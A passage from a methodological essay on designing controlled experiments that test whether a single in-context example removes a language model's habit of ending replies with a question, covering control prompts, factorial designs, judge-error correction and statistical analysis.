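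This problem matters a lot for the closing question, because every complete reply either ends with a question or doesn't. One solution is to cut the example off before its end. The experimenter could quote the wax question in the user turn, followed by an excerpt from a reply: "Harden the wax with ice from the freezer, scrape it off gently, then iron the …" The excerpt has 15 words, as many as the original reply, and doesn't show how the reply ended. This doesn't work if the example is an invented assistant turn, because the end-of-turn marker would come right after the cut, making the example a reply that ends mid-sentence.

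If closing questions fell from 80% to 50% with the cut-off example and to 30% with the full one, about 30 points of the 50-point drop would come from features the two examples share, and the other 20 from the full example's ending.

Models also copy from text on another subject, so such text is not a safe neutral control. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found that accuracy fell when a model read several candidate solutions to a problem before answering it. In a preregistered control, the researchers replaced the candidates with coherent solutions to unrelated problems, at a similar length. This reproduced much of the loss, and the remaining difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant.

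That result may be due to the length or layout of the prompt, or to the answers displayed in it. In the control condition, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched the answer to one of the unrelated problems, so the control text was apparently causing errors of its own. The paper does not determine the separate role of each factor.

### The opposite example

An opposite demonstration shows the behaviour that the treatment example is meant to remove. The experimenter can make the two examples identical except for the last sentence. The treatment version of the wax reply ends "… through brown paper. Test a corner first." The opposite version ends "… through brown paper. Is the cloth cotton?" Both final sentences have four words, and the examples share the same topic, tone and hint that the next reply should match, so a difference between the two conditions must come from the last sentence.

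For a habit with only two possible states, a prompt with the opposite example is probably the most useful single control. However, the opposite example can also change the model's behaviour. If the rate of closing questions is 80% with no example, 95% with the opposite example and 30% with the treatment example, the two examples produce a gap of 65 points, but the treatment example changed the default by only 50. The experimenter therefore also needs to test the prompt without an example. The report on the Terminator experiment gave no such baseline.

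For each of 36 behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) prepared instructions and sets of five examples that encourage the behaviour, and matching ones that discourage it.

### Taking the example apart

The experimenter can also delete the reply and keep the question, so that the prompt contains "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" followed by the basil request. This tests whether the topic alone, or the presence of another question, changes the ending. However, the model will probably answer both questions. Replacing the first question with a line such as "Another customer asked how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth" avoids that but also changes the format.

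The experimenter can also keep the question and pair it with a reply to something else, such as "Soak the pan overnight in warm water, then scrub off the rest with baking soda." This mismatched reply has the same length, manner and plain ending as the original but doesn't answer the question. If it removes closing questions as often as the original does, the example doesn't need a correct answer to have this effect. If it removes them less often, the result is harder to interpret, because an irrelevant reply can itself make the model's responses worse, as in the tests of URIAL.

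Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known experiment with mismatched outputs in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. Across 26 datasets, nearly all the models scored between 0 and 5 percentage points lower than with the original labels. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, and the models kept most of their gain over a prompt without examples.

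Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, did about as badly as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples helped mainly by showing the permitted labels, the kind of text and the layout, and that pairing each text with its correct label contributed little.

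The finding is narrower than its fame suggests:

- The "12 models" are six models that the researchers scored in two ways each.
- A random label is often correct. With two permitted labels, about half of the examples stay right. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification.
- The averages hide large differences between datasets. On sentences from financial news, random labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points.
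- The smallest prompts with examples had four of them, so the experiment says nothing about one.

Random labels cause the most trouble in a one-shot test. If the experimenter picks the single example's label at random from two, the "mismatched" condition contains a correct example half the time, so it is better to choose the wrong label deliberately.

Larger and newer models also seem to rely more on the pairing of inputs and labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave models from the Qwen3-VL family 32 examples with shuffled labels. The score of the 235-billion-parameter model fell from 81.1% without examples to 57.5% with them, while that of the 2-billion-parameter model fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%. The small model's result looks like those of Min and colleagues, but the large model's clearly doesn't. These tasks involve images, so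 the results may not carry over to text. The same paper also gives a reason to be careful with off-topic controls, because examples about the colours of animals improved counting accuracy by 2.5 points, while other unrelated examples reduced it.

Scores alone may not show why a mismatched example had no effect. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) adds a copy rate, the share of predictions that equal the label of the most recent example. If shuffled labels do as well as true ones and the copy rate is high, the model is probably following the format and the latest answer rather than how labels relate to inputs. For the wax example, an experimenter could count how many basil replies mention ice or brown paper, and how many are a single imperative sentence.

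### Random text

To test length alone, the experimenter can replace the example with random words. Instead of the wax reply, the prompt might contain "lantern of seven although brisk copper under maybe tilt garden for rope eleven soft window", with similar nonsense in place of the question. Both versions of the reply have 15 words, but they should match in tokens rather than words, and unusual words often break into several tokens.

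Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, argues that studies of what examples do inside a network need a control that replaces the examples with random text. Ovcharov gave 12 open models Ukrainian news texts to classify, using prompts with and without examples. The prompts with examples were five to eight times as long. Ovcharov measured the angle between the activations with and without examples at the position where each model starts its answer, then repeated this with random text in place of the examples to estimate how much of the change was due to length.

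According to the abstract, length accounts for 40% to 79% of the internal change. The paper's results table gives a wider range, from about 11% for Qwen3 32B to 79% for Llama 3.3 70B. Only three of the 12 models are above 40%, and the median is about 22%, so in most of these models, most of the change came from something other than length.

Ovcharov also reports that the part of the change not due to length predicts how much examples help, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, while the total change does not (0.20). These two figures don't seem to use the same kind of correlation. The rank correlation for total change, calculated from the published table, is about 0.41. The control still improves the prediction, but by less than the paper implies, and ten models are too few to be confident about the difference.

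Ovcharov also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which did slightly worse with examples than without. Blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to the examples raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, which Ovcharov takes as causal proof that the examples harm the model. On 204 test items, that is a gain of about seven correct answers, and the new total is about two higher than the total without examples. Ovcharov does not report how many answers changed in each direction, so chance remains a possible explanation. The test also used only one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. And the block closed only the direct route, because the text to be classified comes after the examples and its tokens could still carry information from them to the last token.

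Random text has a more basic problem as a control for behaviour. As Ovcharov acknowledges, it differs from a real example in much more than length, because it has no grammar and an unnatural mix of words. A model might drop its closing question after 25 words of random text because the text makes no sense. Length alone is an unlikely cause if the habit persists after random text. But if the habit changes, the experimenter can't tell whether length or nonsense caused it, and should rely on a neutral example in ordinary language. Ovcharov's experiment doesn't help here, because it measured the models' activations after random text, not their answers.

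The effect of prompt length can change direction. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) lengthened a prompt that had one well-matched example, either by repeating that example or by adding examples from unrelated problems. Both kinds of padding improved accuracy at first, but as the prompt kept growing, both eventually pushed accuracy below the score with no examples. A length control is therefore valid only at the length the experimenter tested.

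### Stating the behaviour

An instruction such as "Stop when the advice is complete, and do not end with a question" states the rule that the wax example only implies. If the instruction removes the habit and the example doesn't, the model can end plainly, and the example probably failed to convey the rule. If neither removes the habit, the model's prior is probably strong.

The instruction also adds text to the prompt, so it needs a control too. A suitable control is another instruction of the same length about something unrelated, such as "Use British spelling, and give all temperatures in Celsius and not Fahrenheit."

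*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that this matters. The researchers divided prompts into four components: a task instruction at the top, the example inputs, the example labels, and a short line repeated after every input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" They then removed or corrupted each component in tests of ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on ten datasets with 100 test items each. Prompts that included examples had four examples each.

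GPT2-xl, the smallest model, scored 28.1 with examples and no instructions. Adding both kinds of instruction raised its score to 40.7, but instructions made of random words raised it to 40.4. Without the random-word control, the researchers would have concluded that GPT2-xl was following the instructions. Llama-2-70B scored 49.1 without instructions, 48.2 with random words and 64.5 with the real instructions, so the meaning of the instructions mattered for this model.

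Their test of labels shows a different problem. When they replaced the labels in the examples with random words, the scores of nine models fell below 8. But they still counted only the original labels as correct, so a model that always used the new labels scored zero. The same problem would arise in the wax example if a control prompt led the model to end with "Let me know if you need more" and the experimenter counted only question marks.

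### Combining an instruction with an example

Developers often test a long prompt by removing one part at a time. This can give the wrong answer when two parts do the same job. Suppose a prompt contains both the wax example and the instruction against closing questions, and that the model ends with a question at these invented rates:

| | No example | Wax example |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 80% | 12% |
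| Instruction | 10% | 8% |

Removing both the example and the instruction from the full prompt raises the rate from 8% to 80%. Removing only the example raises it to 10%, and removing only the instruction raises it to 12%, so testing each removal separately makes both parts look almost useless.

The table is a two-by-two factorial design, which means that it includes every combination of the two parts. It gives the effect of the example twice, once without the instruction (80% to 12%, a fall of 68 points) and once with it (10% to 8%, a fall of 2). The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

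interaction = (rate with both − rate with instruction only) − (rate with example only − rate with neither)

Here the interaction is −2 − (−68) = 66 points. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up and you can safely test each part separately.

Some interactions in percentage points appear only because a rate can't fall below zero, so it is worth repeating the calculation in log-odds. Here the example lowers the log-odds by about 3.4 without the instruction and by about 0.2 with it, so the interaction is clear on both scales.

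Shivagunde and colleagues' results contain a real two-by-two. These are average scores for OPT-66B, a base model (a second table in the paper has 38.6 in place of 39.6):

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 4.7 | 39.6 |
| Both kinds of instruction | 2.0 | 45.9 |

The instructions lowered the score by 2.7 points without examples and raised it by 6.3 points with them. An experimenter would therefore have called the instructions harmful after adding them to the bare test item, but helpful after removing them from the full prompt. No change of scale can remove this interaction, because the effect changes direction. The scores without examples are so low partly because most of the tasks accept only an exact match, and a base model that hasn't seen the format rarely produces one.

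Removing a part can also break the match between the example and the request. When the researchers deleted the repeated line from OPT-66B's four examples but left it after the test item, the score fell from 45.9 to 20.3. Restoring the line in just one example raised the score to 41.9, and a prompt without the line anywhere scored 43.7. The drop in this model therefore seems to come mainly from examples that no longer look like the test item. The researchers interpret such drops as evidence that repeated text helps, but the prompt without the line scored higher while repeating less text. An experimenter who edits the layout of the wax example should make the same edit to the basil request.

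Each additional part doubles the number of prompts, so three parts need eight prompts and four need 16. Braun varied three parts (an instruction, five examples, and an answer already filled in) and used seven of the eight combinations. Braun left out the bare question, which contains nothing to encourage or discourage the behaviour. This was reasonable because Braun was extracting internal directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, but the bare question is the one condition that a study of defaults can't omit. Piao and colleagues' audio experiment also left it out.

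### Where to put the example

The same example can have very different effects in the system turn, in the user turn and as an invented assistant turn. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, gave chat models three examples and an instruction to answer in a single letter or word. They measured how often the replies kept to that format:

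| Model and task | Everything in the user turn | Instruction in the system turn, examples in the user turn | Instruction in the system turn, examples as earlier exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 20% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, science questions | 60% | 87% | 99% |
| Llama-2-13B, common-sense questions | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama-2-13B, science questions | 0% | 0% | 77% |
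| Llama-2-7B, science questions | 0% | 0% | 9% |

GPT-4o followed the format at least 99% of the time regardless of where the examples were placed, so changing their placement had little room to improve the result. These models are all old, and a current model may behave more like GPT-4o than like Llama 2.

The third arrangement changes the format of the examples as well as their role. In the user turn, each example is one line, with a heading such as "Example 1" and a dash before the answer. When the example is an earlier exchange, the assistant turn contains only the answer. A model could learn from this to stop after one letter, just as it might stop after the first sentence of a reply about basil. A fairer test of the role would keep the wording the same in every position.

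Better formatting did not always come with better answers. When the examples were rewritten as exchanges, nearly all of Llama-2-13B's replies to the common-sense questions had the right form, but its correctness score fell from 36 to 28. On film genres, the score rose from 75 to 85.

The effect of placement also depends on the rest of the prompt. On the science questions, moving GPT-3.5's instruction from the user turn to the system turn lowered compliance from 73% to 39% when the prompt had no examples. With three examples in the user turn, the same move raised compliance from 60% to 87%.

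Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the wording fixed and moved a block of five examples between four positions in ten open models: the beginning and end of the system prompt, and the beginning and end of the user's message. Moving the examples from their usual place at the start of the user's message changed up to 45.5% of predictions when a model with 1.5 billion parameters sorted news articles. On arithmetic problems, more than 90% of predictions changed for nearly all the models and positions. In summarisation, nearly all the outputs changed when the examples came last, but the researchers counted a summary as changed if its score moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on accuracy, giving a maximum of 20 percentage points in one place and 50 in another.

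On average, the examples worked best at the start of the system prompt and worst after the question, but the best position depended on the model. On the arithmetic problems, moving the examples from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message cut the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. In the 70-billion version, the same move raised it from 21.5% to 88%.

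An experimenter should therefore put the example where the finished product will have it, and use the same position in every condition. If the example appears as an earlier exchange, the controls need an earlier exchange too. Otherwise the request is the first turn in one condition and the second in another, and a model might well ask fewer closing questions later in a conversation regardless of what the example shows.

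### A working set of conditions

Few experiments need every control. For the closing question, a sensible minimum is five prompts: the four cells of the two-by-two, plus the opposite example. The other controls are worth adding if the example has an effect and the experimenter needs to know why. Any single example may have an unusually strong effect, so it also helps to write several matched sets, such as sets about wax, a squeaky hinge and limescale, each with its own controls. The experimenter should choose the conditions and decide what counts as a closing question before reading any replies.

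| Condition | What it keeps from the prompt with the wax example | What a difference from that prompt would show |
|---|---|---|
| No example | The basil request | Some feature of the example matters |
| Neutral example, cut off before its end | Topic, tone, length and placement | Seeing a complete, plain ending matters |
| Opposite example, ending with a question | Everything except the last sentence | The kind of ending matters |
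| Wax question without a reply | Topic | The reply matters, through its content, manner or format |
| Wax question with a mismatched reply | Question, length, manner and plain ending | The reply has to fit the question |
| Random text | Length and layout | Something besides length matters, unless the nonsense itself disturbed the model |
| Instruction without an example | The basil request | Stating the behaviour and showing it have different effects |
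| Instruction with the example | The whole example | The instruction adds to the example or interferes with it |
| Same example in another position | The wording of the example | Placement matters |

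## Measuring the shift and its uncertainty

Suppose the experimenter sends a model 200 household questions three times: alone, after a neutral demonstration, and after the wax example. Before comparing the 600 replies, the experimenter has to label whether each one ends with a question. Mistakes in these labels can make a real effect look smaller or suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

### Labelling the replies

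The simplest method is a rule, such as checking whether the last character is a question mark. It always gives the same response the same label, but it misses offers such as "I can also explain how to freeze the leaves".

Token probabilities avoid the noise of sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests where the model answers in its first token, because the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly. This doesn't work for a closing question, which comes at the end of the reply. The experimenter could supply a fixed basil reply, stop after the advice, and read the probability that the model ends its turn there, but the model might never have written that reply. The probability of a reply can also vary a lot between versions of a prompt even when the replies are identical, according to *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt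 sensitivity.

Many researchers use another language model as a judge. A judge can recognise an offer without a question mark, but it makes errors of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these errors with two numbers. Applied to closing questions, sensitivity is the share of replies with a closing question that the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for replies without one. On average, the judge then reports

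measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Their example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It would turn true rates of 80% and 30% into 78% and 48%, so a fall of 50 percentage points would look like a fall of 30. Solving the equation for the true rate corrects this:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

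For the 48%, this gives (0.48 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 30%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because the experimenter has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled. With 100 hand-labelled replies of each kind, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the corrected 30% a standard error of about 8 points. If people labelled all 200 treatment replies instead, the standard error would be about 3 points. For a habit this easy to recognise, labelling the replies by hand is better than using such a poor judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that people's labelling mistakes distort the estimates of the judge's error rates, so the hand labels also need to be accurate.

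The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every condition. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it reads. Suppose 80% of replies end with a question with or without the wax example, but the example makes those questions harder for the judge to spot. If the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while its specificity stays at 0.95, the measured rate falls from 73% to 57%. To guard against a false effect like this, the experimenter should hand-label a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which prompt produced which reply.

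Running the same judge several times is a poor check on measurement error. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing one judge's temperature moved its scores by at most 0.6 points, while changing the format of the judge's prompt moved them by more than 5 points in one pairing of judge and model. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated the safety of 141 replies. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%.

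These figures overstate the problem for a comparison of two prompts. If the same judge labels both conditions with equal strictness, that strictness mostly cancels out of the difference, but the shrinkage that Lee and colleagues describe does not.

### The size of the effect

Assume from here on that the labels are correct, and that the invented results are as follows:

| Prompt | Replies ending with a question | Rate | Log-odds |
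|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 160 of 200 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Neutral demonstration | 130 of 200 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Wax example | 60 of 200 | 30% | −0.85 |

The wax example lowers the rate by 50 points. If the neutral demonstration really is neutral, 15 of those points come from having any example at all and 35 from what the wax example shows. The log-odds fall by 2.23, of which 0.77 comes from having an example and 1.47 from its content. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

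Reporting the change in percentage points as well as in log-odds lets a developer see how many replies will change. Each difference also needs an interval. If the three sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval is about 42 to 58 points for the total fall, 26 to 44 for the part due to content, and 6 to 24 for the part due to having any example. Relative to its size, this last estimate is much less certain than the other two.

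### Comparing replies question by question

Because every question appears with both prompts, the experimenter can also count how many replies changed:

| | Question after the wax example | No question after the wax example |
|---|---|---|
| Question with no example | 50 | 110 |
| No question with no example | 10 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 120 questions where the ending changed. If the example had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. The test statistic is

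(110 − 10)² / (110 + 10) = 83.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of experiments, and a value of 83.3 or higher in far fewer than one in a billion. The continuity correction that some software applies lowers the statistic to 81.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The ten replies that gained a closing question could have gained it by chance, so they don't show that the example backfired. If every reply has an 80% chance of ending with a question, two runs of the same prompt will differ on about 64 of the 200 test questions. Running the baseline twice shows how many differences to expect by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test in its method.

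*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures how many answers change between prompts separately from how far the answers move towards a particular label. In the running case, 60% of the replies changed and the net movement was 50 points. Two runs of the baseline could differ on 32% of replies with no net movement.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because some questions elicit the behaviour more often than others in every condition. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of scores are equally variable, have a correlation of 0.5 and contain no sampling noise. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't follow from the formula. Here pairing only reduces the standard error from 4.3 to 4.2 points, because the correlation is about 0.05. The counts are close to the 112 losses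 and 12 gains we'd expect if, within each condition, every question were equally likely to elicit the behaviour.

Sampling several replies to each question also reduces noise. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 replies per prompt. Differences between replies to the same prompt made up about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

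Extra replies can't remove the variance that comes from differences between questions, however. In Miller's example, the questions' true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one reply per question, two replies cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. The experimenter should average the replies to each question before calculating the standard error, because replies to the same question aren't independent.

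Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test where the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

### One example is not every example

The 200 questions establish what this wax example does, but they provide almost no information about other examples with plain endings, because all the treatment replies followed the wax example. Concluding from this evidence that "one example removes most closing questions" is probably the most common mistake in this kind of experiment.

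*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's 1973 account of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, long known to psychologists, to language models. A researcher who compares a few nouns with a few verbs may find a difference that is real for those words but doesn't hold for other nouns and verbs. Testing more people on the same words doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose that the experimenter instead divides the 200 questions at random among five examples, 40 to each, and that the rates of closing questions are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is still 30%. The usual formula treats the 200 replies as independent:

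√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 3.2 points

This gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%. But the aim is to learn about examples in general, and there are only five of them. The standard deviation of the five rates is 15.8 points, so the standard error of their average is

15.8 / √5 = 7.1 points

With so few examples, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from about 10% to 50%. If the baseline was 80% in each group, such examples could plausibly lower the rate by 30 to 70 points on average.

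Replies that share an example form a cluster. Miller's general formula for clustered standard errors gives 6.3 points here because it does not adjust for a small number of clusters. On real benchmarks where groups of questions share a passage or are translations of each other, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the naive ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles clustering, paired comparisons and multiple tests.

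More questions per example would barely narrow the interval. Some of the spread in the five rates is noise from having only 40 replies each, and removing it leaves a true spread of about 14 points between examples. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error with five examples would still be 6.3 points. Using 20 examples with ten questions each would reduce it to about 4.4 points for the same 200 replies, giving an interval of roughly 21% to 39%.

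If the budget allows, running every example with every question is better still. The experimenter can then fit a mixed-effects model, which gives each question and each example its own offset:

log-odds = baseline + treatment effect + question offset + example offset

The statistical model treats the offsets as random draws from a wider population, so its uncertainty estimate covers questions and examples that the experimenter didn't test. Estimating the spread between examples well takes more than a few of them, and the neutral demonstration also needs several versions.

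One of the ten prompts in Haase and colleagues' experiment contained a single example, about using the bottle to store yarn, and it did not significantly improve originality. That result is based on about 1,200 replies but only one example, so it doesn't show whether other examples would have an effect. A more surprising use might have changed the models' answers.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones, and notes that the two require different calculations. The same distinction applies to examples in a prompt. A developer who will ship exactly this wax example needs to know only its own effect, so the experiment doesn't have to generalise to other examples and the narrower interval is correct.

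### The wording of the request

The experimenter also has to choose how to word the requests, and early research suggested that small differences in wording could change the results a great deal. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first took as the answer whichever option the model gave the highest probability. The accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, then ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the model's written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper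 also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

A judge wasn't essential. On mathematics problems, a careful rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

The evidence for stability is weaker on harder questions. Hua and colleagues also measured how similarly the templates ranked the models, using a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. For the four open models, judging raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Human annotators found that all 12 templates led to the same verdict for 73% of questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, so an average can stay steady while many individual answers change. Sampling did not cause these changes, because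 the models always took the most likely token.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, conclude that even frontier models are sensitive to their prompts. They made changes that preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the average losses from the worst change of each kind:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
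|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 4.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 14.8 points | 0.0 points |

The researchers attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' correctness to these changes to the prompt, and about half in most of the open models. These shares are upper bounds, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of a change from sampling noise. Picking the worst of several changes also exaggerates the losses in accuracy. The models had to reply with an answer letter, so some of the losses may be formatting failures of the kind Hua and colleagues describe.

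The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded and reformatted instructions, while in the other paper the largest losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 came from damaged text. Claude's loss of 0.4 points from paraphrases fits the view that current models handle new wording well, but GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points does not.

Both papers measured correctness, so neither shows how much the wording of a request affects whether the reply ends with a question. A cautious experimenter would write each household request in several ways and treat the versions as one cluster.

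### Floors, ceilings and sample size

An effect is hard to see if the habit is very rare or very common at baseline. If the baseline were 99%, a fall of 2.23 in log-odds would lower the rate only to 91%, a drop of 8 points instead of 50. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers often add 0.5 to the counts of replies with and without the habit before calculating them.

*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), which tested demonstrations on a robot control model, screened its tasks for this reason. Of 73 candidate tasks, 57 had success rates below 25% and four had rates above 85%, which left only 12 in the range where the choice of demonstration could make a clear difference. An experimenter can screen household questions in the same way, but should then collect new baseline replies, because some questions have moderate rates in a small screening run only by luck.

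Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, with one reply per question in each condition, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / (difference)²

If replies to the same question are nearly independent, as in the running case, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 questions, and detecting a fall to 75% takes about 1,090. The formula gives only 11 for a fall of 50 points, but its approximation is unreliable for so few questions.

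This calculation covers one fixed example, and generalising beyond it requires testing more examples. If rates varied across examples as much as in the five-example case, the experimenter would need about 13 examples, with 40 questions each, to estimate the average rate to within 10 points.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The previous section's table lists nine controls to compare with the wax example. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 37%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.6%. Experimenters can also name one main comparison beforehand, such as the wax example against the neutral demonstration, and describe the rest as exploratory.

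A dose-response curve, which plots the shift in behaviour against the number of examples, adds more comparisons, so a single test for a trend is better than a separate test at each number. The experimenter should draw several random sets of examples at each point. If every two-example prompt has the same second example, the curve can't separate the effect of having two examples from the effect of that particular one. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), examples that clearly identified a rule gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, with the task and number of examples held fixed. A second curve, made with neutral examples, shows how much of the change comes from a longer prompt.

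The curve may not be smooth. As Romanou and colleagues added more typos to a prompt, accuracy fell fairly steadily, but it fluctuated as they added more spaces and line breaks. An experimenter who expects a steady decline should still test whether one example raises the rate and later ones lower it.

Choices made after reading the replies can change or even reverse the result. Messing cites a study in which deliberately choosing the labelling model and prompt could reverse 68% of statistically significant effects. Before collecting the main data, the experimenter should therefore write down what counts as a closing question, how to treat refusals and cut-off replies, which judge and judge prompt to use, and how many replies to collect.

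The plan should also state how small an effect would count as no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. The experimenter can set limits, such as 5 points in either direction, and claim that the example leaves the habit unchanged only if the interval for the difference falls entirely inside them. If the true rate is 80% with and without the example, about 1,100 questions are needed for an 80% chance that the interval will fall inside these limits. An experiment with 200 questions can therefore detect a large effect but is far too small to rule out a small one.

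## Telling prompt-driven behaviour from behaviour rooted in the prior

Suppose that closing questions fall from 80% to 30% when the wax example is in the prompt, and that the controls confirm that its plain ending caused the drop. The ablation shows that this text changes the rate of the behaviour in one model, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. It doesn't show that the habit was never deeply rooted, or that it didn't come from training. Finding out where the behaviour came from takes further tests, some of which require a second model.

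### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The habit disappears after the removal of one part | The habit needed that part in this prompt | Training may have supplied the habit, with the part only triggering it |
| The habit survives every single removal | No single part was necessary | Two parts may do the same job, or the request may contain a cue |
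| One opposite example ends the habit | The model can behave otherwise, and little evidence is enough | The habit may still come entirely from training |
| Only many examples end the habit | One example was not enough | The prior may be strong, or the examples may be weak |

A habit can depend on a line in the prompt that never mentions it. For example, a cooking app's system prompt might begin "You are a warm kitchen companion", and deleting that line might cut the share of replies that end with a question from 80% to 10%. Since the line doesn't mention questions, the model probably learned to associate them with warmth during training. Another model might respond to the same line with exclamation marks instead.

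A behaviour can survive prompt ablation without being rooted in the prior. If an instruction and an example each produce the same behaviour, removing only one may change nothing, so each can appear to have no effect. Removing all instructions and examples at once solves that problem, but it leaves the request and the markers that open the assistant's turn, which may also cue the behaviour. For example, "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" sounds conversational, and a chat model might end its response differently if the request were "Storage instructions for cut basil:". If the behaviour persists across many topics, wordings and formats, a cue in the request becomes a much less likely explanation.

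A habit that one opposite example can override may still come from training, because training can produce weak tendencies as well as strong ones. The plain ending that replaces the closing question is also a trained behaviour, so the example may only have changed which of two learned behaviours the model favours.

Needing many examples is also ambiguous, because the prior may be strong or each example may have a weak effect. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the number of examples needed to reach 50% depends on the ratio between the prior, b, and the effect of one example, γ. With α at 0.4, a prior of −4 and an effect of 1.5 require about 5.1 examples, as do a prior of −2 and an effect of 0.75. The zero-shot rate of the demonstrated behaviour distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1.8% in the first and 12% in the second. If both rates were too low to measure, the experimenter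 would need another way to tell a strong prior from weak examples.

### The same prompts in two versions of a model

One way to separate the effects of the prompt from those of training is to run the same prompts on two versions of a model that differ in one piece of training. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *Behavioral Couplings* by training a model (apparently Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters) on 1,000 synthetic documents about a fictional character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text.

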